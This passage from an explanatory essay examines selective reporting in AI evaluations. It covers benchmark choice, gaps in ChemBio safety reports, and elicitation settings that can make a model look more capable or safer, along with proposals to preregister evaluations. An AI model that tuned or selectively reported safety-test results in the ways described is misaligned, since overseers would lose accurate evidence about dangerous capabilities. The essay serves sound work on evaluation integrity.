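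A buyer comparing two models will therefore often find that their developers reported different tests. But the figures cannot show that anyone suppressed a bad result. A benchmark may be missing from an announcement because the developer disliked the score or never ran the test. The score may also be in the model report, a longer document describing the model and its tests. Baack and colleagues left these reports out of their data. They call the advertised benchmarks a "curated subset" of the developers' internal tests, which is likely, but they did not measure how much the developers left out.

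Fragmentation also has causes other than selective reporting. The study's definition of a generative model includes image, audio and video models as well as text models, and these need different tests. About 28% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for some of the models released that year. Conversely, if all 11 developers had reported the same five benchmarks, their models would have been easy to compare, but each company could still have been hiding dozens of poor results.

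Baack and colleagues also found that developers changed what they said a benchmark measured. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but developers presented it that way in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others, they presented it as a test of reasoning or of work as an autonomous agent, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This is closer to HARKing than to outcome switching, because the measurement stays the same while the claim it supports changes.

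### Safety tests

Omissions matter more when developers use tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used a checklist called STREAM to examine how three companies reported tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covered OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. STREAM came out after the reports, so the companies had not promised to meet its criteria.

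Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the reports gave a sample question from a benchmark or fully described the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and other settings used to draw out the model's performance. None stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusion about the model's abilities. Without such a statement, a company can explain away a worrying score after seeing it, for instance by deciding that the test measures book knowledge and not practical skill. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. These thresholds are the closest equivalent in the three reports to a prespecified primary outcome, but Anthropic did not explain how results on several benchmarks would combine into a verdict.

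Leaving out a comparison can matter as much as leaving out a result. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and showed moderate improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the same chart. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. On the virology test, the experts answered a harder version than the model did, so that comparison favors the model.

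The virology test is also a hard case for the analogy. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it to measure how well someone can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer, and its new model, o3, scored 59%, the same as its older model, o1. SecureBio later tested both models in a format that requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format may have hit a ceiling that hid the improvement.

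In a trial, an auditor who found this would suspect that the investigators had changed the outcome's definition, because the published version was the reassuring one. But SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had no recommendation to depart from, and the report stated which format it had used. Nobody outside the company knows whether it also tried the harder format. The report may have misled readers about a dangerous ability even if OpenAI ran only one version of the test and reported it faithfully. Reed and colleagues criticize the report for not explaining how the choice of format might affect the result, although OpenAI had given such an explanation for another benchmark that it modified.

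Their study covers three reports and one kind of risk, and they warn that it may not represent current practice. They also thought that reports had become more detailed over time. They accept that reasonable people could score some items differently, although two analysts scored most of the tests independently and the companies had a chance to object.

### How AI evaluations differ from trials

Outsiders can often check an AI result, because anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost of a trial. This is how LMArena exposed the gap between the two versions of Maverick within a week, whereas the reanalysis of Study 329 came 14 years after the paper. Safety tests are harder to check. One of Anthropic's was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, which outsiders could not rerun. Nor can they retest a model variant that its developer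 never released. Even with a public benchmark, if the developer does not fully describe its elicitation, someone who gets a different score cannot tell whether the developer was lucky, selective or better at prompting.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time, which gives developers a legitimate reason to drop them. Once most models answer nearly every question correctly, a test no longer separates good models from better ones. Models may also have seen the questions during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Clinical outcomes such as death or blood pressure do not become useless because earlier drugs did well on them. Retiring a benchmark on which every leading model scores 95% is therefore different from dropping one because the developer's own model scored badly. Readers can partly check which reason applies by looking at rivals' scores.

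However, quality does not seem to explain all of developers' choices. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions that Baack and colleagues found came after that report.

Developers can also change the model to suit the test, whereas investigators cannot redesign a drug halfway through a trial to improve patients' depression scores. A company that tests variants on Chatbot Arena receives conversations from the site that it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of such data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena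 pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. If it does, a developer could publish every score it obtained and still give a misleading picture of its model's quality.

Finally, whether a high or low score makes a company look good depends on the test. Drug companies want large benefits and few harms, and they measure the two separately. But in AI, the same knowledge of biology can produce an impressive score in an announcement and an alarming one in a safety report. A company that wanted to look good in both would use many attempts and carefully tuned prompts for the announcement, and a single attempt with plain prompts for the safety test.

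The best of ten attempts overstates what an ordinary user will get from a single question, but it may come closer to what a determined attacker could get by trying repeatedly. In a safety test, it is more worrying if the developer leaves out a high score or never tries a stronger form of elicitation. OpenAI's report on o3, as Reed and colleagues quote it, describes evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities".

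## Proposals to preregister AI evaluations

Developers could supply the missing plan by preregistering their evaluations, which means depositing a time-stamped plan before running the tests. The plan could state which tests and metrics the developer will report, which elicitation settings it will use, and what result would change its decision about the model. Each of these details would expose a different kind of selective reporting, as these imaginary examples show.

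| What the plan fixes | Example | What a reader could then detect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and metrics | Accuracy on five named benchmarks | A benchmark missing from the announcement, or a new one presented as planned |
| Elicitation settings | One attempt per question, with web search and a stated prompt | A score from the best of ten attempts, or a safety test run without web search |
| Decision rule | Extra safeguards if the model beats human experts on two of three biology tests | A threshold that moved after the model crossed it |

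A developer that registers only its benchmarks can still try fifty prompts on each and publish the best score. If it also registers its prompts and other settings, it can still decide afterwards that a worrying result doesn't count. The plan also has to identify the exact model, or the developer could test 27 variants under it and report only the best.

### Protocols and checklists

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. At step 3.2, before the main data collection, the evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date. The plan states the evaluation's purpose, the methods and the reasons for choosing them, and the intended analysis. The evaluators can make it public or show it only to selected parties, such as a review board. At step 6.4, they file a final report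 and explain any departure from the plan.

The protocol allows evaluators to deviate from the plan if they explain why, and at step 5.1 they may adjust the analysis after a first look at the data. Such an adjustment is riskier than the declared change in the heart disease trial described earlier, which was made after a masked analysis. The protocol also covers tests and settings better than decision rules, since it leaves out how to turn results into a decision about releasing a model.

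Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with five existing studies, to which they applied it retrospectively, and one hypothetical case. They designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams and accept that it may not cover everything a large laboratory does for its most advanced models.

STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports, addresses the decision rule. Under criterion 6.ii of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a developer must at least state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, the criterion would give full credit even to a developer that said it had registered nothing.

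Their sample answer describes an imaginary company that, before running any tests, gave the British and American government testing institutes its rule for moving a model to a higher risk tier. The model would move up if it met at least three of five conditions. One was that the model beat the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another was that novices did at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help. Such a rule specifies in advance how to combine several results into one decision. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 did not explain how it combined its results.

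Criterion 4.iii requires a developer to report the results of any major variation in test conditions that is relevant to safety, such as different tools or safeguards, or to state that it tried none. A company that tested a model with and without web search would not meet the criterion if it published only the more reassuring score.

Vaccaro (2026) describes many such choices in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper is about behavioural experiments, in which researchers give a model a game, a dilemma or a negotiation and study how it responds. Researchers choose the model, the prompt's wording, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the computing budget. They also decide how often to retry, what to do when the model refuses to answer, how to turn its text into data, and which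 statistical test to use.

To show how much a researcher's choices can affect the result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented their agreement as evidence that the finding was robust.

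Vaccaro's template requires researchers to specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings and the rule for handling refusals. Those who plan to test several models or prompts must list them all and report every result. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. Suppose someone tried fifteen prompts and registered the one that worked best. If there were no real effect and the prompts' results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result in the expected direction would be 1 − 0.975^15, or about 32%.

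Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their questions and metrics are fixed. But developers still choose the prompts, tools and number of attempts.

### Registering for the next model

Clinical trial investigators can register a plan before the data exist, but a researcher using an existing language model can run a study secretly, see the result and then register the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this when researchers use models to label or judge data. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

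They tried this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, a model judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 was written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the researchers took the correct share of AI reviews to be zero. In the second, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change people's diets, so the model should have picked the second day about half the time.

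The team wrote 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the examples, the randomness of the answers and whether the model handled items one at a time or in batches of ten. Some prompts nudged the model towards the false conclusion. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs. The team first ran all 11 configurations on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

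On 25 March 2026, they registered the datasets, configurations, thresholds and eligibility rule. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had succeeded on OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the last model released before the plan, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, including five released after Grok 4.20, 17 of 23 hacks in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diet task failed on the next model.

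Thomas and colleagues disclose in a footnote that the comparison with GPT 5.4 departed slightly from the plan, which had not listed that model among those already tested. By their figures, a comparison with GPT 5.3, the latest of the other 13 models, would have given five failures out of five, so the change did not make the result look better.

A larger problem is that the threshold in the diet task is easy to reach by luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, and Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%. In that task, 44 of the 184 usable results reached the threshold. If results on different models were unrelated, about 76% of the hacks would have failed to carry over to another model, and 73% did. Many of the hacks were therefore probably due to chance, and testing the same model on a fresh set of diaries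 might have eliminated them.

If the model is released after the plan is registered, the researcher cannot have already run the study on it in secret. Waiting for a new model would not be enough without registration, because four of the six models released after 25 March still gave a false result under at least one configuration, and a researcher free to try different configurations could have found it. The median wait from a randomly chosen date to the next release is about ten days.

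A developer can use its next model long before the public can, so this method can't stop it from testing the model in secret. The method would better suit outside evaluators, who could register their tests and settings before a company releases a model and run them as soon as it comes out.

### Who preregisters now

The main institutional example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 statement that the institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality, which makes preregistration sound mainly like a planning tool. A plan kept inside the institute would help its staff, but readers would not be able to use it to check for missing results.

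In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute said it aimed eventually to "clearly define in advance which evaluation results we would consider above the threshold". It already developed prompts on separate tasks from those in the final test, to avoid tuning the prompts to the test questions.

Some academic teams also preregister, with varying strictness. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, fixed its dataset, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal test. It also limited how often the researchers could modify the system, and kept every failed attempt. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, has a public plan and a list of deviations. But its methods section says only that the team registered the plan before posting the paper, which does not establish that the plan came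 before the data.

Teams that preregister AI evaluations do so voluntarily. AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration when Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams reviewed the field in *Reproducibility* (2025). NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions.

The AI evaluations most like clinical trials are human uplift studies, which randomly assign people to do a task with or without an AI system. But STREAM's criteria cover only benchmarks, and Carro and colleagues consider their protocol less suitable for studies of people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for uplift studies and warns that researchers often under-report or omit departures from their plans.

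### Objections

In 2023, John Horton and colleagues questioned whether preregistration makes sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from trying many setups. Medical researchers register systematic reviews for a similar reason, since anyone can reanalyse published studies at little cost.

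Preregistration alone does not stop a researcher from running the test secretly and then filing a plan. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose earlier runs, but a dishonest researcher could lie. Carro and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the plan, since even a small change the reviewers require could stop the secret results from matching it. A researcher might also file many private plans and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted, a registration site, blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes every plan public. For a developer testing its own model, the strongest safeguard is probably a set of questions that an outsider holds and the developer has never seen.

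Models and tests also change during development, so an early plan may be out of date by the time of release. Carro and colleagues suggest naming in advance which tests will track progress and which will evaluate the finished model. The developer could then experiment freely with the first group. Vaccaro also allows conditional plans, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot run scores above 90%. A developer could likewise state in its plan when it will retire a benchmark that has become too easy.

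Researchers can also amend a plan openly, but the amendments can become numerous. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation choices affect rankings, records 147 amendments and keeps every negative result. Few readers will work through that many changes to see which ones mattered.

Time is a more serious constraint. Carro and colleagues say their protocol does not suit evaluations on very short timelines, and McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes left only hours or days before a release to interpret safety results. A company could reduce the work by reusing most of its plan from one model to the next.

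Public plans could reveal dangerous information or let developers train their models on the test questions, so evaluators can leave out the questions and give only the test's name, size and scoring rule. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies that test AI, recommends giving the public, trusted institutions and developers different amounts of detail. Evaluators could also keep a plan private and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the plan. If they later released the plan, readers could use the hash to confirm that it was the original.

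Preregistration allows the open-ended exploration that uncovers unexpected dangers, though another worry is that a fixed plan would discourage it. Vaccaro asks only that researchers label unplanned findings and, where possible, confirm them in a new registered study. In safety testing, the label matters less for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. If a tester finds a way to make a model give working instructions for a weapon, the danger is real whether or not anyone planned the test.

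A claim that testers found nothing depends heavily on what they set out to look for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, preregister the types of harm, the failure rates their test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. If 300 randomly sampled prompts produce no failure, for example, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate near 1% may be far too high for a model that answers millions of questions a day.

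A registry may change little if nobody checks it. Medical registries did not stop outcome switching, partly because journals endorsed CONSORT without enforcing it. AI developers publish their own reports, so usually no editor can refuse one. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require preregistration and funders to consider requiring it, but this would do little about company announcements. Carro and colleagues leave open who would maintain a repository of plans.

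Preregistration may help even if nobody checks the plan against the published results. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, although careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister. Checking could also take less work than in medicine. If developers listed their benchmarks, metrics and settings in a standard format, software could do most of the comparison that COMPare's researchers did by hand. Someone would still need the authority to demand corrections, which COMPare did not have.

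### Alternatives

Instead of preregistering, developers could publish every score they obtain, as Singh and colleagues asked Chatbot Arena to do for private variants. Readers could then allow for selection even without a registered plan. But they would have to trust that the list was complete, and a list of several hundred scores would not show which tests the developer had considered most important beforehand. If the developer had also registered a plan, readers could check the list against it.

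Outside evaluators could reduce the conflict of interest that arises when companies test their own products. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that better methods cannot reduce it. To prevent selective reporting, the evaluators would have to commit to publishing before they see the results, because a developer that can veto publication can still hide a bad score. They would also need their own plan, since they too choose prompts and settings. An auditor hired to check a company's procedures could find unreported results only with access to the company's records of every test run.

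Standard reporting formats make published results easier to compare. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Its practices are voluntary, so it could not require a developer to disclose a bad score.

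Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, put about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into a common format. They found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. The format makes missing settings easy to see, but when a model has no score on a benchmark, readers cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld the result. Reuel and colleagues leave it to preregistration systems to handle commitments made before a test.
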